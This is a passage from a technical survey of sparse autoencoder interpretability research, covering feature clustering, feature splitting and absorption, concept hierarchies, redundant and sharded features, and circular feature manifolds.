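Here $m$ is the total edge weight in the network, $e_c$ is the weight inside group $c$ with each edge counted from both ends, and $K_c$ is the sum of its members' edge weights. The fraction $K_c^2/2m$ is the weight expected inside the group if the edges were placed at random. Raising the resolution $\gamma$ produces more, smaller groups.

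In the four-feature example with $\gamma$ = 1, modularity is 0.45 when the features are grouped as AB and CD, 0 when they form a single group and −0.25 when each is separate. AB and CD remain the best grouping for any $\gamma$ between about 0.1 and 3.8. In a large dictionary with less distinct groups, a small change in $\gamma$ may alter the grouping.

The Leiden algorithm, introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018), starts with every feature in its own group. It visits the features in random order and moves each one to the group that most improves the quality measure, revisiting features whose neighbours have moved. It then refines each group by starting again from single features and merging them only within that group. It picks these merges at random from those that improve quality, favouring larger improvements. Each refined group becomes a single point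 in a smaller network, and the process repeats until the quality measure stops improving.

Leiden's refinement step corrects a fault in an older method, Louvain, which can leave a group in two unconnected pieces when it moves the feature that joined them to another group. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected. Leiden guarantees connected groups, but maximizing modularity can still merge small groups into larger ones.

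### Do features that fire together point the same way?

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model. They counted a feature as firing if its value exceeded 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired in the same 256-token block. They then applied spectral clustering to several co-activation measures, including phi and Jaccard.

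When the features were split into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the English group divided into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The team named the groups using the Pile's record of each document's source. Counting over 256-token blocks favours groups that follow document type, so the match between groups and sources is less surprising. *An Analysis of Co-occurring Clusters Focusing on Topic Features of Documents* (Kato and Kobayashi, 2025) found that co-activation clusters mostly captured either grammar or concepts. When Kato and Kobayashi reclustered the features whose firing depended most on topic, the new clusters matched document topics consistently but only to a limited extent.

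The comparison with directions is more informative, because co-activation clustering doesn't use them. Li and colleagues also clustered the features by decoder cosine similarity and measured how well the two clusterings agreed, using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-activation group from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. Phi gave the best match on both tests. The clustering agreement was 954 standard deviations above a control with shuffled cosine-cluster labels, and the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above a control with random directions.

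These numbers leave little doubt that directions and co-activation are related, but they do not measure how strongly. With 16,000 features, even a weak relation would be many standard deviations from chance. Firing frequency could also explain part of the relation, because phi tends to be higher for pairs with similar frequencies, and the dense features studied by Sun and colleagues share a small part of the activation space. Shuffling directions only among features with similar frequencies would test this. Features with similar directions had higher phi values at both layers examined, but the effect was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12.

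### From 65,000 features to 814 groups

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) grouped features to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. An SAE may split one behaviour into many narrow features, so they looked for differences between the preferred and rejected responses in groups of features rather than in individual ones.

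Their dictionary for a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features. They give its layer as 24 in the main text but 20 in the appendix. They recorded whether each feature fired on each sample of the SAE's training text, computed normalised mutual information for every pair of features, and kept the top 1% of pairs. They then grouped the features in the resulting network with the Leiden algorithm and dropped groups with fewer than four features, which left 814 groups.

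A dictionary of this size has about 2.1 billion pairs, so the top 1% is about 21 million edges, or an average of about 650 per feature. The rule would keep that many edges even if no features were related. Mutual information also ignores the sign of a relation, so a group may contain features that never fire together. Two such features have a mutual information of 0.22 if each fires on 30% of samples, but only 0.002 if each fires on 1%.

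For each pair of responses $i$ and group of features $R$, the team computed

$$u_{i,R}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}b_{i,g}$$

where $b_{i,g}$ is 1 if feature $g$ fires on more than 1% of tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. If four features in a group of ten pass that level only in the preferred response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the score is 0.3. The team also sorted the response pairs into 512 clusters by which groups of features were active in either response. They could then see where in the dataset a group was unusually common in the preferred responses.

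This analysis showed that Dolci contains examples that reward compliance with unsafe requests. After training on Dolci's preferences, a model did worse on a safety test than it had before. More generally, the scores predicted which groups of features would change in the model's responses, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (1 is perfect prediction).

That is good evidence that the features are useful for auditing a dataset, but weaker evidence for these particular groups, because averages over random groups of the same features might also predict the changes well. The team checked that each preference effect had the same sign in two halves of Dolci, but this does not test the grouping because the groups were the same in both halves.

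### Comparing the tokens around activations

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tried a more elaborate similarity measure on 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 small. They ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, e-mails and several languages. For each feature, they took the 30 most common tokens near its stronger activations and made a graph by linking any two that appeared near each other at least three times.

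This gives every feature its own small network of tokens. The comparison ignores which tokens these are. Each token gets a number based on how often it occurs with the others, and this number is then averaged with its neighbours' numbers over three rounds. Features with similar distributions of these numbers count as similar. The team then reduced the similarities to two dimensions and used k-means to group the features into ten clusters.

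To judge the clusters, they labelled each feature as symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed according to its top tokens, and measured purity:

$$P=\frac1N\sum_c\max_y n_{c,y}$$

where $n_{c,y}$ is the number of features in cluster $c$ with label $y$, and $N$ is the total number of features. Purity is the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster.

| Similarity based on | Overall purity | Purity of mostly alphabetic clusters |
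|---|---|---|
| Token networks | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0.000 (no such cluster) |
| Counts of top tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Counting each feature's top tokens did better than the network method on both measures. Even the Jaccard index of two features' top-token lists reached an overall purity of 0.839. The test somewhat favours these methods because the labels come from the same tokens.

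The network method's lead over decoder directions is also smaller than it looks in the table. Every cluster based on decoder directions was mostly symbolic, so that method's purity of 0.754 equals the share of symbolic features, and putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would give the same score. The network method's purity of 0.760 means that about 12 more features match their cluster's majority type, all because of one cluster in which slightly more than half of the features are alphabetic. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present their method as a complement to token counts. It would also be hard to scale up, because the full dictionary of 24,576 features has 144 times as many pairs.

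### Testing a clustering

Clustering algorithms return groups even from noise, so a researcher needs to know what the same procedure produces when the features are unrelated. One way to find out is to shift each feature's record of firings along the text by a different random amount, much as Jedryszek and colleagues shifted protein labels, and then repeat every step, including the threshold and the clustering. Shifting across the whole sample removes all relations between features, while shifting within each document keeps those that come from a shared subject. A top-1% rule gives the same number of edges for the shifted data, so it is more useful to compare the edges' scores.

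A shuffling test shows only the effect of what was shuffled. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues shuffled the starting numbers attached to the tokens in their networks, and purity rose slightly, from 0.757 to 0.768, so those numbers contributed little to the result. When they removed the edges, purity fell to 0.754, the score from putting everything in a single cluster.

Testing groups against the data used to form them is a much weaker check. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) builds families of features from a co-activation matrix, then uses the same matrix to compare co-activation inside and outside the families. Co-activation would likely be somewhat higher inside the families even if the matrix were noise, because the method groups features that co-activate.

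Running a clustering algorithm several times shows how much the groups depend on its random steps. The runs are usually compared with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how much two clusterings agree on which pairs of features belong together. It is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance agreement. Comparing quality scores alone is less informative. For example, the purity of the token-network clusters varied by only about 0.002 over ten random starts of k-means, but it could not have fallen below 0.754 in any run.

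Agreement between similarity measures is stronger evidence when the measures use different data. Phi and Jaccard are computed from the same counts, so they may agree because of something peculiar to the text sample. Decoder directions don't depend on that sample. The token-network clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.002 with the clusters based on directions and 0.208 with those based on token counts. Disagreement alone does not show which clustering is wrong, since features for different days of the week can belong together without having similar directions.

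Testing on held-out text shows whether a group depends on a few unusual documents. Suppose two features each fire 100 times in 10 million tokens, and 20 of those firings coincide in one long document. Their phi is 0.20, the same as for the frequent pair in the earlier table, but in another sample it could easily be zero. The researcher should therefore form the groups on some documents and measure co-activation within those groups on others, without splitting any document between the two sets. The classifier test by Li and colleagues held out features instead of text, so it can't reveal this problem.

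Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues repeated their clustering on artificial Python code, and the new groups matched those from mixed text with an adjusted Rand index of 0.944. Such close agreement is surprising if the groups reflect kinds of text. Their method ignores which tokens appear, so it may instead group features by something like how densely connected their token networks are, which could stay the same when the text changes.

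## Do features form a hierarchy from general to specific?

Clustering can group a feature for dogs with a feature for animals, but it does not show that one is more general than the other. To find that order, researchers compare a small dictionary with a larger one for the same model and check whether broad features divide into narrower ones. They also search within a single dictionary for narrow features that fire only when a broader one does.

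### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting for cases where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no apparent pattern until the team decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text written in base64. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features.

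The smallest dictionary also had features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These were puzzling, because the model could get the same effect without using its MLP. Larger dictionaries had many "P" features, each with its own context and predictions, so the single "P" feature was probably a blend of these.

The team traced such splits by linking features from different dictionaries when their activations were similar enough on the tokens where either fired. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which predicted words like "denominator", was linked to a narrower one for machine learning, which predicted "dataset" and "classifier". The links did not form a tree, because features from one dictionary could merge as well as split in the next. The number of branches means little, since the team chose the similarity cut-off partly to keep the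 diagram small.

Splitting alone does not show that the model has a hierarchy. The model might represent both mathematical text in general and each of its branches, or it might represent only the branches, which a small SAE merges because it has too few features to separate them. Bricken and colleagues lean towards the second view, conjecturing that an unlimited dictionary would return a definite list of narrow features and that a small dictionary summarizes that list.

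### New features and merged features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that splitting accounts for only part of what a larger dictionary adds. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its features, so they could add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing the information in that feature. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and the added feature duplicates it.

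They applied this method, which they call stitching, to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Because testing every combination would have taken too long, they classed a GPT-2 feature as new if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, a rule that predicted the change in error fairly well. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. Such a feature has no parent in the smaller dictionary from which it could have split. The 43% depends on the cut-off, which they chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for Gemma.

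Other features had close relatives in the smaller dictionary, and some had several. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. "Blue square" would then look like a child of both "blue" and "square", although the model may have no separate unit for blue squares.

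To split such combinations into parts, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This meta-SAE has 2,304 features and uses about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test, GPT-4o-mini tried to pick a feature out of five options using the descriptions of its parts. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often have been enough.

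The meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that features in a large dictionary are partly combinations of features from smaller ones. This account is incomplete because the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the directions. If the parts count as parents, the Einstein feature has six, including one for spelling.

### Finding parents within one dictionary

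Within a single dictionary, a program can look for parents in the activation table. It takes feature A as a parent of feature B if A nearly always fires when B does, and B covers only part of A:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_B}\ge 0.9,\qquad P(B\mid A)=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}\ \text{well below}\ 0.9$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of tokens on which features A and B fire, and $n_{AB}$ is the number on which both fire. In the Danube table, F3 ("water and ice") fires on four tokens, including both of the tokens where F2 ("rivers") fires. The rule therefore makes "water and ice" a parent of "rivers".

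The second condition keeps two copies of the same feature from becoming each other's parents. Neither condition rules out dense features as parents. A feature that fires on 95% of all tokens will fire on about 95% of any unrelated feature's tokens, so it would become a parent of almost every feature in the dictionary. The program therefore has to compare $P(A\mid B)$ with how often A fires overall, or remove features with an implausible number of children.

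### Absorption

The rule also assumes that a general feature fires wherever its concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on the first letter of a word, which has a clear right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, then found the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to each probe.

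In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 features, the feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for "short" in its various forms fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of the S direction.

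When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature, the model's answer changed far more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had much effect, so the feature had been supplying the information that the word starts with S. They call this feature absorption. It differs from ordinary splitting, in which, for example, one dictionary had separate features for words starting with a capital and a lower-case L. A researcher can find and combine those two features, but the exceptions that absorption creates look arbitrary.

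They measured absorption by counting the words for which the probe was right, every main feature for the letter was inactive, and one other feature similar to the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts, because it misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

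### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose that a model represents "animal" and "dog" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, $a$ and $d$. A token about a dog then has the activation $a+d$, and a token about any other animal has $a$. Chanin and colleagues analyse a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder direction |
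|---|---|---|
| "animal" | $a-\delta d$ | $a$ |
| "dog" | $d$ | $d+\delta a$ |

On a dog token, "animal" has the value $1-\delta$ and "dog" has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,a+(d+\delta a)=a+d$$

which is perfect for every $\delta$. The two values add up to $2-\delta$, so the average sparsity penalty is

$$p_{\text{dog}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other}}$$

where $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of tokens about dogs and about other animals. Absorption lowers the penalty without adding any error, and the minimum is at $\delta=1$, where "animal" is silent on dogs.

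This proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions. The penalty that Templeton and colleagues used multiplies each value by that length, so full absorption would still reduce the penalty for a dog token, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

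Absorption can also be partial. In one simulation, the strength of the general property varied from input to input. The general feature had a value of 1.00 when its property occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific property was also present at the same strength. When the specific property was present and the general property was somewhat weaker, the general feature did not activate.

### How a hierarchy loses its dogs

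In a hypothetical sample, 1,000 tokens are about animals, including 400 about dogs and 300 about cats. Without absorption, the "animal" feature fires on all 1,000, including every dog token, and the "dog" feature fires on 40% of them. The rule correctly makes "animal" a parent of "dog".

Now suppose that "dog" absorbs the animal direction, so "animal" fires on only 20 of the 400 dog tokens. $P(\text{animal}\mid\text{dog})$ falls from 1 to 0.05, and the link disappears. The link to "cat" remains because "animal" still fires on all 300 cat tokens. The resulting hierarchy includes cats among the animals but leaves out dogs, even though the model represents both in the same way.

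Absorption reduces co-activation but makes the decoder directions more similar. Before absorption, "animal" and "dog" have directions $a$ and $d$, with a cosine similarity of 0. Afterwards, "dog" points along $a+d$ and the similarity is 0.71. Comparing directions could therefore recover a link that co-activation misses, although cosine similarity does not show which feature is the parent. The similarity may be much lower in real cases, such as the 0.12 for "short". Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the mismatch that absorption creates between encoder and decoder, and they hope that meta-SAEs will help.

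A parent feature that disappears as the dictionary grows may also return in a still larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the smallest dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model, one feature for the prefix "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" examples. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best "a" feature fired on only 24% of them, because a separate "ab" feature fired instead. In the largest dictionary, the best "a" feature fired on 95% of them, and the "ab" feature was also present.

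The parent feature's return in the largest SAE is more likely due to that SAE's higher limit on active features than to its size. The largest SAE could use 128 features per text and the small ones only 32, and the dip disappeared when the team let the small SAEs use 128 too. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing size or sparsity does not solve absorption, but they studied single tokens inside language models. In their SAEs, raising L0 also made the letter features less precise.

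### Matryoshka training

Another remedy is to change the training. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its features each time. In one version, the dictionary has a fixed order and the loss adds up the errors from larger and larger portions of it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_m\|x-\hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. If "animal" is in the first portion and "dog" is not, that portion has to reconstruct dog tokens without "dog". Its squared error on such a token is 2 if "animal" does not fire and 1 if it fires with a value of 1. The loss therefore penalizes absorption, which it did not do before.

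A second version varies the number of active features instead. It ranks the features by strength separately for each input, then reconstructs the input from the 64 strongest, the 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary.

### Six kinds of SAE compared

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions and four other designs on image data. An ordinary TopK SAE was the baseline. EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. MP-SAE picks features one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones didn't. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy of 361 general features, each with 16 specific ones below it. All the dictionaries had about 6,144 features.

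The team trained them on activations from three models. CLIP learned from images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. For Gemma, they used the residual stream at layer 26 of 35, at the positions that represent image patches. The images came from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to evaluate them.

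H-SAE came with its own hierarchy. For the others, the team made feature A a parent of feature B if at least 90% of B's total activation fell on images where A also fired. They ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 images, and removed small isolated families and any feature whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. They also dropped direct links between features that were already connected through a longer chain. A feature could still have several parents.

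They then scored each hierarchy on seven measures.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar the images are on which a feature fires |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the top images of a parent's children are to one another |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
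| Activation dominance | How often the parent's value at least equals the child's when both fire |
| Refinement frequency | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's value and its strongest child's, on images where a child fires |

As a check, they applied the first three to ImageNet, a photo collection with a human-made hierarchy. Abstractness scored 0.94, so the measure mostly agrees with human judgement there. But it treats any feature with varied images as general, so a parent that fires on an incoherent mixture would also score well.

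The hierarchies for CLIP differed greatly in size and depth. The last column gives the average Jaccard index between siblings, a measure of how often they fire on the same images.

| SAE type | Features in the hierarchy | Links | Features at the third level or deeper | Sibling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 | 0.024 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 | 0.023 |
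| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 | 0.320 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 | 0.000 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The ordinary TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parent features often fired more weakly than their children and usually fired without any child. EWG-SAE was no better and often slightly worse. Both Matryoshka designs had more consistent activations, but with nested dictionary sizes, abstractness was close to chance, so the parents were no more general than the children. MP-SAE reconstructed CLIP's activations most accurately but showed no hierarchy, probably because its method discourages similar features from firing together.

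Every design had families in which the parent's value fell as its children's values rose, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Full absorption barely affects the scores, because only links that pass the 90% rule enter the hierarchy. A missing feature, such as one for dogs, makes the hierarchy smaller but doesn't directly lower any of the seven scores.

Nested sparsity levels gave by far the deepest hierarchy, and some of it makes sense. One branch runs from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. Another puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", which probably reflects the captions CLIP learned from. But parents were clearly more general than their children only between the top two levels, and the levels below those looked much alike.

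Overlap between siblings casts further doubt on the hierarchy's depth, because many of the extra features may repeat one another instead of adding finer distinctions. Sibling similarity does not distinguish related features from near-copies, so Grandien and colleagues also measured how often siblings fired together. About 1,700 features in this hierarchy, or half of them, had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. For CLIP, the average overlap with the closest sibling rose from 0.07 at the first level to 0.49 at the second and did not rise further, although the team places the overlap mainly at the lower levels.

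### Hierarchies built into training

A hierarchy that SAE training imposes is weak evidence that the model itself has one. H-SAE had 5,776 parent-child links for all three models because its designers fixed that number in advance. Its abstractness score was near zero, and many of the child features did not respond to any recognisable concept. In a Matryoshka SAE with a fixed order, common features would tend to come first even if the properties in the data were unrelated, because they do the most to reduce the error of the smallest portion of the dictionary.

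The shallow hierarchy from the TopK SAE is better evidence, because nothing in its training rewards parent features and absorption works against them. A third of its features still formed families, and the relations between general and specific features were mostly sensible. But these links could come from things appearing together in the photographs. If nearly every picture of a tennis racket also shows a tennis match, the two features will fire together in any model that represents both.

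Researchers can still use Matryoshka training to decide where to look for parent features that absorption has hidden. They could then test a proposed link on something the training did not control, such as the language model's answers. If the model represents dogs as animals, removing the "animal" direction should impair its answers about dogs as well as cats.

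## How many distinct concepts does a dictionary hold?

Splitting and absorption change the features in a dictionary without any change in the model, so the number of live features is not a count of concepts. Duplicate features make that number too high, and features that respond to several unrelated things make it too low. Some concepts, such as the time of year, vary continuously. When a dozen features each cover part of one, the right count isn't obvious.

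### What a one-to-one dictionary would need

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out five criteria for a dictionary whose features can serve as units of explanation. The criteria are that no two features represent the same concept, the features together cover every concept, each feature represents only one concept, no feature is dead, and only a few features are active on any one input. If a dictionary met the first four, its features would match concepts one to one, so the number of features would equal the number of concepts.

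The researcher fixes the dictionary's size before training. If a layer represents 10,000 concepts, a dictionary of 4,096 features has to omit or combine some of them, and one of 65,536 has to contain dead features or duplicates. The number of concepts also depends on the level of detail, since the months of the year could be one concept or twelve. Zhang and Wang therefore define their third criterion only for a list of concepts at a stated level of detail.

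### Near-duplicate directions

Zhang and Wang call two features redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They took this cut-off from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and applied it to hundreds of SAEs, mostly for small language models.

The share of features that have a near-duplicate is easier to interpret than the share of all pairs that are redundant. The share of pairs is the simplest summary, but it can look negligible even in a very redundant dictionary. If each of 16,384 features had exactly one duplicate, half of the dictionary would be superfluous, but only 8,192 of its 134 million pairs would be redundant, or 0.006%.

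Zhang and Wang also ask which features have near-duplicates. They rank features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on a token:

$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average live feature. The dominant features usually had the most redundant pairs at any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9. Redundancy varied widely. In one family of SAEs, for a tiny model that writes children's stories, up to 28.6% of the dominant features had a near-duplicate, while JumpReLU dictionaries had very few near-duplicates.

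Many dead features point in almost the same direction as another feature, which complicates the count. Zhang and Wang therefore excluded features that never fired on a sample of about 12,000 tokens. In a related count, excluding such features removed between 1% and 52% of the redundant pairs, depending on the SAE design. The filter also discards many rare but working features because the sample is so small.

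Something in training must have brought the directions of matching dead features together. In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of several of these models' activations, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, and a cosine of 0.7 is 19 times that. This makes it unlikely that dead features match because their directions have barely moved from their random starting points, as Zhang and Wang suggest.

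Similarity in direction also only roughly predicts similarity in meaning. Across 95,206 pairs of features, the rank correlation between decoder cosine similarity and label similarity was 0.42. A cut-off of 0.7 will therefore merge some features that people would describe differently and leave separate others that they would describe the same way.

### Feature sharding

Two features can also write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has several features that write the colour direction instead of a single colour feature, and each fires only in one context, such as a particular grammatical role. A researcher who traces the model's answer to one of these features might conclude that the grammatical role mattered, when the model was using only the colour.

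A real example comes from a TopK dictionary of 65,536 features for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One feature fires on the definite article "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The cosine similarity between their decoder directions is 0.74, but between their encoder vectors it is only 0.21. In the test sample, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

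Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was firing. Both directions raised the score of the next token "aim", on average by 0.56 and 0.61 over 18 prompts. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

This shows that the two features affect the model's output in much the same way, at least for this token. The result is less surprising given that two directions with a cosine of 0.74 would usually have similar effects, and that the controls were pairs with dissimilar directions. The test also doesn't establish whether the features represent one concept or two. Both might be labeled "a noun comes next" based on their effects, but they fire on different grammatical categories, definite articles and possessives.

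Clean cases like this are a minority. Among pairs of features with similar decoder directions, an average of 21.5% fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which could mean that one is general and the other more specific. Over 60% of the pairs fit neither pattern.

### Features that mix concepts

Mixed features are harder to count because the weights don't show how many concepts a feature responds to. Zhang and Wang use labels to estimate the extent of the problem. A language model writes a label from a feature's 20 strongest passages, then uses the label to rank three new passages by how strongly the feature fires on them. Random guessing would get the exact order right one time in six. The model scored 61.8% on the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% on the rest.

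The gap is small and was not statistically significant for two of the seven SAE designs. A low score can also come from a poor label rather than a mixed feature. The prompt limited labels to 15 words to stop the model from listing several unrelated triggers, but the labels averaged about 23 words. A test on 210 SAEs trained on artificial data is more direct because the true concepts were known. The dominant features were again less likely than others to fire within a single concept.

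Duplication and mixing are therefore both worse among the features that contribute most to the reconstruction. Duplication makes the number of features too high as an estimate of the number of concepts, and mixing makes it too low. The sizes of these errors vary between SAEs, so no standard correction factor can convert a number of features into a number of concepts.

### Concepts that form a circle

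Each concept so far has had one direction, but concepts that take a range of values can form a curve or surface in the model's activations, called a feature manifold. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A single direction couldn't do this, because the first and last days would be at opposite ends of a line.

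In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for weekdays, colours, ages and temperatures at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found rings for days and months in Mistral-7B. Moving an activation around a ring changed which day or month the model predicted. These experiments are evidence that the models use the circles and that the circles aren't just a by-product of plotting.

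### Twelve features on one circle

Suppose a model places the twelve months on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one feature for each month. The decoder directions point 30° apart:

$$d_k=(\cos 30k^\circ,\ \sin 30k^\circ),\qquad k=0,\dots,11$$

On the word "February", only the February feature fires, with a value of 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. The directions of the twelve features all lie in one plane, so they span two dimensions. The only variable is the position in the year.

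The SAE could cover the same plane with four features, one for each end of two axes, since feature values can't be negative. But February, at 30°, would then need two of them, with values of 0.87 and 0.5. The sparsity penalty depends on the sum of the values, which is 1.37 here and 1 with the twelve-feature design. The four-feature design's penalty averages 1.24 over the year. Training with this penalty would therefore favor twelve features, even though four are enough for a perfect reconstruction.

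Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general version. If a concept fills a sphere of two or more dimensions, and the penalty is not too strong, adding a direction inside that space lowers the best achievable loss even when the existing directions already span it. The proof covers penalties on the sum of the values, but not TopK.

Grouping rules add further answers to the question of how many things the twelve features represent:

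| What is counted | Rule | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | Fires at least once | 12 |
| Distinct directions | Go round the year, dropping any feature with a cosine of 0.7 or more to one already kept | 6 |
| Dimensions | Smallest space that contains all the directions | 2 |
| Linked groups | Join features with a cosine of 0.7 or more, directly or through others | 1 |
| Variables | Position in the year | 1 |

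The "distinct directions" rule gives six only if the program processes the months in calendar order. If it started with January, April, July and October, it would drop all the others and count four. The "linked groups" rule depends heavily on the threshold. Neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.866, so a threshold of 0.86 gives one group and a threshold of 0.87 gives twelve. The single group includes both January and July, although their directions are exactly opposite.

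### How many features can one manifold absorb?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points from a circle. The larger SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, and each division reduced the loss slightly. They are concerned that a large SAE might keep subdividing common manifolds instead of learning rarer concepts.

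They model this as a problem of allocation. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and the SAE gives it $n_i$ features, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),\qquad p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)},\quad L_i(n)\propto n^{-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly concepts become rarer, and $\beta$ sets how much an extra feature helps with a concept the SAE already has. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

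$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would hold five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up most of an SAE's 100 million features, so the SAE represented only 3 million concepts.

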